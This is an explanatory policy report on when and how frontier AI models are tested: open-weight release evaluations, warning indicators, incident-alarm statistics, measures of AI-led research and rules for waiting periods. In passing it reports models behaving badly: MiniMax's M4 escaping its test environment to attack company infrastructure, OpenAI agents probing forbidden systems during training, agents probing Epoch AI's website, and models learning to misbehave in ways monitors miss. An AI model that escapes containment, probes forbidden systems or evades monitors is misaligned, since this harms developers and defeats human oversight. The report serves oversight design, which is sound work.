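A general ranking is a poor substitute for such tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's expected lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared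 with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that an attempt at this attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

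AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and recent events show that this lag is short. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. About seven months later, anyone could download a model that matched the later Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

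Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If an open model only matches something cheap and widely available, withholding it would sacrifice the benefits of openness and prevent little harm. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test existing models alongside the new one, as OpenAI did.

Every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and the strongest open model scores 70. Five companies in turn each publish a model that scores 8% more than the last, and each can fairly argue that it has added little. The fifth model scores about 103 (70 × 1.08⁵), which is above the danger threshold, and none of the companies can withdraw its model. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. A regulator therefore needs a limit that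 doesn't change when somebody publishes a stronger model.

The result also depends on what the baseline includes. A closed model should count only to the extent that a criminal could use it without the developer noticing. Otherwise a company could justify publishing dangerous weights by pointing to a rival's model with the same abilities, even though the rival monitors and restricts its use.

A moving baseline makes one part of the evaluator's job easier, because an attacker gains little from improving an old model once other companies have published much stronger ones. The test then only has to cover the modifications that people could make while the model is among the best available. This helps only if the newer models were themselves safe to publish.

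### What developers checked before publishing

DeepSeek built this kind of comparison into a policy that it published on 3 December 2026. It requires separate approval for offering a model as a service and for publishing its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe three tiers:

- **L1** models are weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish them under its standard procedures.
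- **L2** models match or exceed the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its "red lines" (outcomes it considers unacceptable), reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval.
- **L3** models match or exceed the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

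DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so low scores in some areas cannot offset a dangerous capability in another. The red lines also give the two upper tiers a limit that does not depend on what competing models can do. L1 has no such limit, so if the strongest open model were already dangerous, a slightly weaker one would need to pass only the ordinary safety tests.

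DeepSeek will test every model intended for open release without its server-side safeguards. This test is necessary but weaker than OpenAI's, because the model keeps its refusal training and gets no extra training in dangerous skills. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee draws its members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. The company has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Future model cards will list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model, but outsiders may be unable to check those reasons. The policy is still a clear improvement for a company that Transformer had criticised for skipping safety tests on its V3.2 model.

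Practices varied widely among the other developers that released open models in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write that account, which does not include the evaluation results.

The American company Thinking Machines published the full weights of its Inkling model at launch in July but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than is usual for American developers. Later that month, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argued for robust safety testing and staged releases.

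In a staged release, the developer opens a model to more people step by step and can stop before releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach. Staging works only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July, having already announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, the British and American institutes published a preliminary assessment, which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. The eleven days between launch and deadline are barely enough for a light round of tests, and a company that has promised a date will find it harder to withhold the weights.

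*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes a different precaution. The Chinese company MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and plans to offer them to a small number of Chinese research institutions. This will keep the abilities from people who have the weights only if the public version really lacks them. If MiniMax merely trained the model to refuse, those people could probably undo that training.

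None of these accounts describes a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's, even though the newest open models are far better at hacking than gpt-oss was. Before a developer announces a date for an open-weight release, the regulator should ask which modified versions the developer tested, how much it spent on modifying them and what fixed limit it applied.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

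Open weights have large benefits, including for testing. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, retrain it and attack it with the tools criminals would use, which an API rarely allows. They can also check the developer's claims without its permission and repeat old tests with new tools years later. These later tests can show how much the original evaluators underestimated the model and how large a margin the next model needs, though they can't undo the release.

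AISI points out that open weights give users a dependable base that the provider can't alter or withdraw. Anyone who runs their own copy therefore avoids unannounced updates. Public weights also gave Gao's team the reference it needed to check commercial Llama services. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, security teams can adapt a model to defend their networks, and speakers of less common languages can improve one for their own use. Wider access also makes people less dependent on a few powerful companies.

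These benefits probably outweigh the added risk for most models. They justify publication least when a model is close to a danger threshold, because even if outsiders quickly find a serious flaw, the developer can't make everyone install the correction. Giving vetted researchers full access to the weights would provide much of the benefit to safety research without publication, but the developer would then choose which critics get access.

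### Harm before publication

A test before publication also misses harm from training the model or using it internally. According to Ma, MiniMax reported that during tests and reinforcement learning, M4 showed it could combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal security as a result. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore needs the same containment and monitoring during training as one that plans to keep them private.

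## Choosing indicators that risk is arising outside the release test

A release test gives no warning when risk builds up elsewhere, such as during a training run, during use by a company's own staff, or in a modified copy of a published model. To detect that risk, an overseer needs other measurements, taken regularly regardless of the launch schedule. In assumption-based planning, these measurements are signposts for the discrete-release assumption.

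### What makes an indicator usable

A useful indicator changes before the harm occurs. For example, a rise in blocked attempts to copy a model's weights leaves time to prevent a theft, whereas stolen weights appear on a criminal forum only after the theft has happened. Internal use is a good place to look for early signs. Companies often use new models to speed up AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

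Somebody outside the company must be able to see or check the indicator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of code output that marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. If every developer published those two dates for each model, anyone could calculate how long staff had used it before release.

The overseer should fix the warning level and a rule for uncertain readings in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's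 indicators. If the warning level had been two, a rule based on the best estimate would not have triggered a warning, even though a rule based on any plausible estimate would have. Either rule is defensible, but a company that chooses between them after seeing the number will be tempted to choose the one that avoids a warning.

Finally, someone has to act when a reading passes the level. OpenAI's responders received a security alert two weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but they let the test continue.

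### Nine indicators

The first five indicators below apply before release, and the other four apply after it. The levels are illustrative, and a regulator would need to adjust them after a year or so of real readings. A "serious incident" here means unauthorised access to someone else's systems, physical injury, or a model escaping its developer's controls.

| Measure | Observer | Level | Action | Likely error |
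|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first internal use to launch | Regulator, from dated access records | 30 days, whether or not a launch follows | Outside test of the version staff are using | A long gap may reflect careful safety work |
| Share of models tested before internal use | Outside evaluator with the full list of models | Below 100% for models at least as capable as the company's best released one | Restrict the untested model to a small group | A token test may count, and the list may be incomplete |
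| Share of serious incidents involving unreleased models | Regulator that receives incident reports | Over 25% in a year, with at least two such incidents | Check containment and monitoring during training and internal use | Small numbers, and incidents that nobody noticed |
| Share of research led by AI | Outside evaluator with internal data | 50%, or a doubling within six months | Assess the whole company, including its oversight of AI agents | Generous ratings, and a large share that adds little speed |
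| Theft of weights | Company security staff and intelligence agencies | One credible report | Tell the government at once and treat the model as published | A skilled thief may leave no trace |
| Gain of the same weights over the system-card score | Any evaluator with access to the model | Half the safety margin stated at release | Full retest, with lower usage limits in the meantime | The first testers may have missed an ability that was already there |
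| Changes found without notice | Outsiders who sample the model's answers | One change confirmed by a repeat test | Demand an explanation within a week and rerun the safety tests | New hardware can look like a new model |
| Serious incidents traced to later modifications | Incident investigators | One | Test similar models with the same modification | Modified copies are hard to trace to the original |
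| Time until somebody removes published safeguards | Anyone who can download the model | Shorter than the developer assumed at release | Give such safeguards no credit in the next release decision | Attackers may have removed them earlier in private |

Claude Mythos Preview would have exceeded a 30-day limit on internal use before release, because Anthropic's staff used it for six weeks before the system card appeared. A model that never launches would also exceed the limit after 30 days of internal use. But a company could stay under the limit by rushing its releases, so an overseer should also check the share of models tested before internal use.

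A gain over the system-card score needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose a model scored 40% on a hacking test at launch and scores 55% a year later. The developer may have changed the model without notice, people may have built better tools, or a model with web access may have found the answers online. The evaluator should first repeat the test with the original prompts, tools and token budget. If the score is still about 40%, the weights probably haven't changed in any relevant way, and the 15-point gain probably comes from the newer set-up. Searching the test records would show whether the model looked up the answers.

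Two of the measures, theft of weights and the time until somebody removes a model's safeguards, come too late to protect anyone from the model concerned. Theft belongs in the table because it turns a private model into something close to an open-weight release without a launch. The time until safeguards are removed should affect how much credit the developer gets for similar safeguards next time.

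### Setting the level of an alarm

For theft, the level can be as low as one incident. Lesser incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, may happen now and then in any large company, so the overseer needs a level high enough that bad luck alone won't reach it but low enough to catch a real change.

Suppose a developer normally has one reportable incident a quarter before release, and four in a quarter trigger a review. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of m per quarter, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents:

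**P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!**

With m = 1, the chances of zero, one, two and three incidents are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%, which add up to 98.1%. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 2% a quarter, or roughly one every 13 years. If the true rate rises to three, the chance of three or fewer incidents is still 64.7%, so the alarm sounds in only about 35% of quarters. At that rate, there is an 18% chance of no alarm for a whole year.

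| Incidents that trigger a review | Chance of an alarm at the normal rate of one | Chance of an alarm at a rate of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |

The right trigger level depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. If an outside team does a review that takes a few days, the better detection from a trigger of three outweighs a false alarm every three years. If the alarm halts a training run, the company could reasonably ask for a trigger of five. An overseer can also keep a yearly count. A trigger of nine incidents in four quarters has the same 2% chance of a false alarm, and an 84% chance of detecting the higher rate once it has lasted a full year.

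These figures are too optimistic if incidents come in clusters. One badly isolated test environment can produce several incidents in a week, so the overseer has to decide beforehand whether to count them as one. If staff run three times as many agents, incidents may triple even though the model is no worse, so the company should report the number of runs alongside the number of incidents. A count also gives trivial and serious incidents the same weight, so a single break-in at an outside organisation should trigger a review.

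### Anthropic's figures for AI's share of research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That rise would have passed the "doubling within six months" level in the table.

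Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Models can rate far more work than a panel of people could, but here they were rating an Anthropic model's contribution, and any bias in their ratings would affect the estimate. Anthropic could check for bias by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings. It could also have the August raters score February's work again, to check that the standard had not changed. A constant bias would distort the estimated level but would not easily explain such a steep rise.

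The share of research that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds research up. If Claude instantly did the 26% of research it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

Anthropic's figures for code are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Claude's share of the company's code was 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% for September in a securities filing in October. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. According to the filing, their output in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold rise was "almost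 certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. The later jump gives more reason for caution, since METR estimated that autumn that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Code output may still set a rough lower limit on the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the eightfold rise implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. A commenter on Kwa's post spelled out the part of the reasoning that concerns bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time at all, they could only double the other work, and would need only twice as much code. Since the engineers produced eight times as much, either the extra code replaced some of the other work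 or much of it was worth little. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed with the conclusion. Another objection was that a company may test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

A more direct test is whether AI can choose what to do next, since research consists largely of such choices. An internal Anthropic experiment gave Claude difficult decisions from real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But a choice that matches the researcher's is not necessarily a good one, and the difficult moments may not be typical of the rest of a project.

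### Surveys and trials of AI's effect on productivity

Staff surveys are easy to run, but people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and detail of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly doubted a reported fourfold gain. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they now work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

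Employees can also judge correctly how much AI speeds up their work but overestimate the value it adds. They may use it for extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. METR (2026) designed a survey to ask about speed and value separately.

A randomised trial would normally be more reliable. Researchers decide at random whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compare the results. But METR (2026) found that developers were distorting such a trial by leaving out tasks they dreaded doing without AI. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will understate the benefit. This problem is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful.

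### METR's October 2026 assessment

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its team spent eleven weeks at the company (12 August to 29 October), doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

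METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The published evidence relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

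The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A regulator with an alarm set at 1.5 would have had to act on one version of the estimate but not the other, so the rule would need to specify the index, the models and the period as well as the level.

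Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. An overseer who relies on released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

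METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The company's pace of model improvement had doubled, and on the simplest reading it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

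The finding may not extend beyond tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the result. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate. Epoch had only about a year of older data for this test, so it could have missed a change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a November 2026 trial in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two lead its index.

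Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. People at METR have also described the result differently. In its review, METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed already to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The assessment is good evidence that progress inside Anthropic has sped up, but it is too imprecise to support an alarm that depends on a small difference.

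### Other proposed measures of research automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures of the extent and effects of automation in AI research. They were especially concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap if AI helps people check the work, or widen it if AI produces more work than people can check. Six of the measures would be useful to someone looking for risk before release.

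| Measure | Possible warning | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | They direct and review AI more and do less of the work themselves | Software can't record thinking done away from the screen |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share may mean that machines are replacing people | A rise in chip prices has the same effect |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people are available to check the work | Companies may keep hiring until automation is almost complete |
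| List of actions AI may take without approval | AI gains permission for more serious actions | Staff may not follow the list |
| Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | The share falls | A model told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Share of AI's work with defects | The share rises under the same level of review | Checks designed for human mistakes may miss AI's mistakes |

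An overseer needs several measures because a single one, such as headcount, can mislead. AI can make each researcher more valuable before it can replace any of them, so a company might employ more people while automation advances. Chan and colleagues advise reading the measures together. For example, they would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI's work were also rising.

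Benchmarks are the easiest measure to collect, but they stop being informative when models approach full marks. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point on all of Anthropic's hacking tests. If scores on such a test stay flat, an overseer should first check whether the model had any room to improve.

Some of the most useful figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, and the use of computing power, and that industry-wide totals be published. Totals would show legislators the general trend but not which company had passed a warning level, so a regulator who may have to act against a particular developer needs that developer's own figures.

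### Missing incidents and managed numbers

An alarm based on incidents depends on which incidents the company notices and reports. In the earlier example, the developer's true rate had risen to three incidents a quarter. If it reports only half of them, the average reported rate is 1.5, and an alarm set at four reported incidents goes off in about 7% of quarters instead of 35%.

Better monitoring can cause the opposite error. Suppose the true rate was always two a quarter, but the company reported an average of only one. If it improves its monitors and catches everything, its reports double, and the chance of an alarm rises from 2% to 14% a quarter although nothing has become more dangerous.

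A company can partly correct its count of real incidents by using the share of planted sabotage that its monitors catch. If the monitors catch half the planted attempts and the company reports two real incidents, four is a better estimate of the true number. This may still be too low because, as Chan and colleagues warn, a model that misbehaves on its own may also try to avoid detection.

The targets of attacks can provide an independent count of incidents. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported three events from the previous month in which AI agents probed its website during an outside company's alignment evaluation. If an overseer received such a report and found no matching entry in the tester's records, that would be good evidence of under-reporting. The count would still miss many incidents, since targets may also fail to notice attacks.

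Companies will also try to influence any number that triggers a review. They could classify staff use as a "research trial", record five related incidents as one, or run a ten-minute test so that a model counts as tested. An overseer can make this harder by collecting dated records as well as the final percentages, and checking a random sample of those records. Written definitions of "internal use" and "test" would also help.

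Training can unintentionally distort incident counts. If a developer trains its model against every kind of behaviour its monitors flag, the count will fall whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to misbehave in ways the monitors miss. METR recommends that anyone analysing a developer's internal incidents also ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. One precaution is to keep a separate monitor whose results the developer never uses in training.

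A company may want investors and recruits to believe that AI does much of its research, but want a regulator to believe that AI does little. The regulator should require the company to report the same figure to all of them, calculated in the same way.

### Results that would support the discrete-release assumption

A fair set of indicators must also be able to show that a release test is enough for a particular developer. Despite the July 2026 break-in, the assumption could still hold for a company that trains less capable models, contains them better or uses them less. It would be reasonable for that company if, over two years, an outside evaluator found that:

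- staff began real work with each model only after it had passed its tests, and the evaluator's list of models matched the company's computing records;
- monitors that caught nearly all planted sabotage found no serious incident involving an unreleased model;
- AI's share of research stayed low, or rose without making the company's models improve any faster;
- the released models kept the same weights, prompts and filters that evaluators had tested, apart from changes the company announced;
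- year-old models, retested with current tools and larger token budgets, stayed well within the safety margins stated at release.

For an open-weight model, the last result would have to include the strongest modifications that outsiders had made.

Two years without a detected serious incident are limited evidence that such incidents are rare. If the true rate were 0.375 a quarter, or one every eight months, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eight quarters (e^(−0.375 × 8) ≈ 0.05). If monitors caught only half of all incidents, the same 5% chance would apply at a true rate of one every four months. A regulator could reasonably reduce checks between launches after such results, as long as it restored the full set after one serious incident or when training began on a much more capable model.

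## Deciding when to test over a model's life

A warning indicator can prompt an extra test, but overseers have to schedule most tests before anything goes wrong. They can tie a test to a training milestone, first internal use, release, a calendar date or a material change. None of these triggers covers a model's whole life, so a good schedule combines several.

### Five triggers compared

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can verify that it occurred | How a developer could avoid it |
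|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training milestone | Dangerous abilities or habits that appear before anyone uses the model | Later updates and tools | An auditor with the company's computing records | Improve the model by methods that use little computing power |
| First internal use | Risk from staff use, including use of models that never launch | Harm during training, and later changes | An auditor with dated access records | Call the use a trial or a safety test |
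| Release | Misuse of the finished product by outsiders | Everything before launch, and later changes | Anyone | Keep the model in-house, or present a new model as an update |
| Calendar date | Any change since the last test, including new tools from outsiders | Problems that begin and end between two dates | Anyone, though only an insider can list all the models due for a test | Make risky changes just after a test |
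| Material change | A new tool or version before it reaches users | Small changes that add up, and tools that outsiders build | Mostly the developer; outsiders can detect some changes from the model's answers | Call the change immaterial, or split it into parts |

Testing at a training milestone, such as an amount of computing power used or a score on a quick automated test, suits dangers that develop during training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming. It calls for outsiders to examine earlier checkpoints, the training tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. The July 2026 break-in supports this, since OpenAI later found that its agents had increasingly probed forbidden systems during one of the training runs. Milestones are hard to place well, because a computing threshold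 identifies a large model but doesn't show when it might start to misbehave.

A rule about first internal use needs a definition that auditors can check against records. One option is the first time a model's output goes into something the company keeps, such as its main code base or the training data for another model. A company could still run long trials without triggering the rule if it threw away the results, but it would gain much less from them.

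Testing on a fixed schedule accounts for tools that outsiders build, which no event inside the company would reveal. The interval between tests is a compromise between speed and quality. Anthropic (2026) reports in its safety policy's change log that it lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, after one round of tests ran three days late. If a change comes at a random time, the longer interval doubles the average wait for the next test from about 45 days to about 90.

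A rule about material changes can require a test before a new tool reaches users. Because developers usually decide what is material, a regulator could list changes that always count, such as giving a model web access, letting it act on outside systems or removing a filter. The rule also needs a limit on the total change since the last full test.

Testing takes time, so the trigger has to come well before the event. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists some typical testing periods. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its launch on 7 August 2025, worked on it for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. That left OpenAI six days to respond to anything METR had found. A company can schedule this much testing before it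 launches a model or adds a new tool, but not before an emergency repair.

### The case for release as the trigger

Because a release is public, a regulator doesn't need inspectors or whistleblowers to find out that a company skipped a test. The regulator also has the most leverage just before launch. By then the company has paid for the training but can't earn anything from the model until it passes, so it has a strong reason to provide access and answer questions. After launch, businesses build the model into their own products, so ordering its withdrawal will hurt them too.

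A release trigger leaves research largely free, because evaluators don't have to test the many checkpoints that never do any real work.

Release also comes just before the largest rise in users. A few thousand employees might use a model before launch, and hundreds of millions of people, including criminals, might use it afterwards. By release, the developer has usually chosen the filters and instructions that the public will get, so evaluators can test the actual safeguards rather than a draft.

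These are strong reasons to keep a release test, but when it is the only test, the company can go on using a model internally while the public waits. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that this widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else can see. The company can use the model to build a stronger one, while society has less chance to understand the technology and prepare for it. When the essay appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for four months, and the public still did not have it. The essay recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

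The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying the release of a dangerous model probably reduces criminal misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because defenders also have to wait. Much of its argument depends on a scenario in which an AI system takes over after automating AI research, but a narrower version doesn't need that scenario. If a regulator delays a model's release for another month, the developer's staff get another month with a model that outsiders can't study. A test required before both internal use and release would avoid this.

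### How companies schedule tests now

Anthropic's schedule has changed the most visibly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set the three-month interval and a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods. The May 2025 version required Anthropic to show that a new model was far enough below its capability thresholds for ordinary safeguards to suffice, or else to adopt stricter safeguards and test again.

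In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around regular reports on the whole company. Version 3.4 requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not there has been a launch. It took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the risk reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing.

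Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale research without human involvement counts automatically. When staff begin using such a model between reports, Anthropic has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

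Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish, counted from the decision rather than from the first internal use. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the current rule had applied and Anthropic had recognised the greater risk that day, the analysis would have been due on 26 March. If it had not decided until 8 March, the system card of 7 April would have met the deadline.

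Neither event requires a test before staff start work. In practice, Anthropic does some checks at that stage, such as its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its review process before internal deployment. An outsider should ask for the date and result of that review, because the 30-day rule doesn't reveal either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, ties safeguards to a model's level of ability. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and the "Critical" level requires safeguards during development. OpenAI still ties publication to launches, promising in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier model release. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this version dealt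 much better with misaligned models in internal use than its predecessor, which had a single sentence on alignment. The critic considered it weak as a commitment, however, because OpenAI generally did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on compliance with Californian and EU rules but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. After the July break-in, it began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the meantime, each paused training run or test had to move to a better-protected environment before it could restart, and safety research had priority. This condition doesn't depend on a launch, and it directly addresses what went wrong in July.

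Google DeepMind also uses levels of ability in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies. The company identifies how a model could foreseeably cause severe harm, then defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The levels fall into three groups: misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Dangers in the last two groups can arise without any outside users.

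A capability level determines what a company must do after a test, but the company also needs a rule for when to test. Otherwise a model can cross the level between tests without anyone noticing. METR found rules on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies typically planned to test during training and before and after deployment. Eight policies also gave conditions for halting development, which a company can apply in time only if it tests during development.

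### Proposals for a waiting period

In November 2026, two proposals would have made companies wait before using a new model internally. On the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, set out a rule that works in three steps:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
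2. For a fixed number of days (X), the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though it may continue training the model.
3. When the period ends, staff can use that checkpoint for other work.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to find, such as those involving large groups of agents, very long tasks or the effects of memory. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weak models would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

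A stricter rule could also bar the developer from training the next checkpoint during the wait. annawang rejected this because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers could also keep improving their methods during the wait and make a larger jump afterwards.

The rule would work even for a model that changes every day, and training would never have to stop. If the developer filed a hash each morning under a 10-day rule, staff would wait 10 days for the first checkpoint and then get a new one daily, always 10 days old.

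Anthropic's chief executive made a similar proposal at the end of the month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei also wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would add two of the triggers in the table above. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait.

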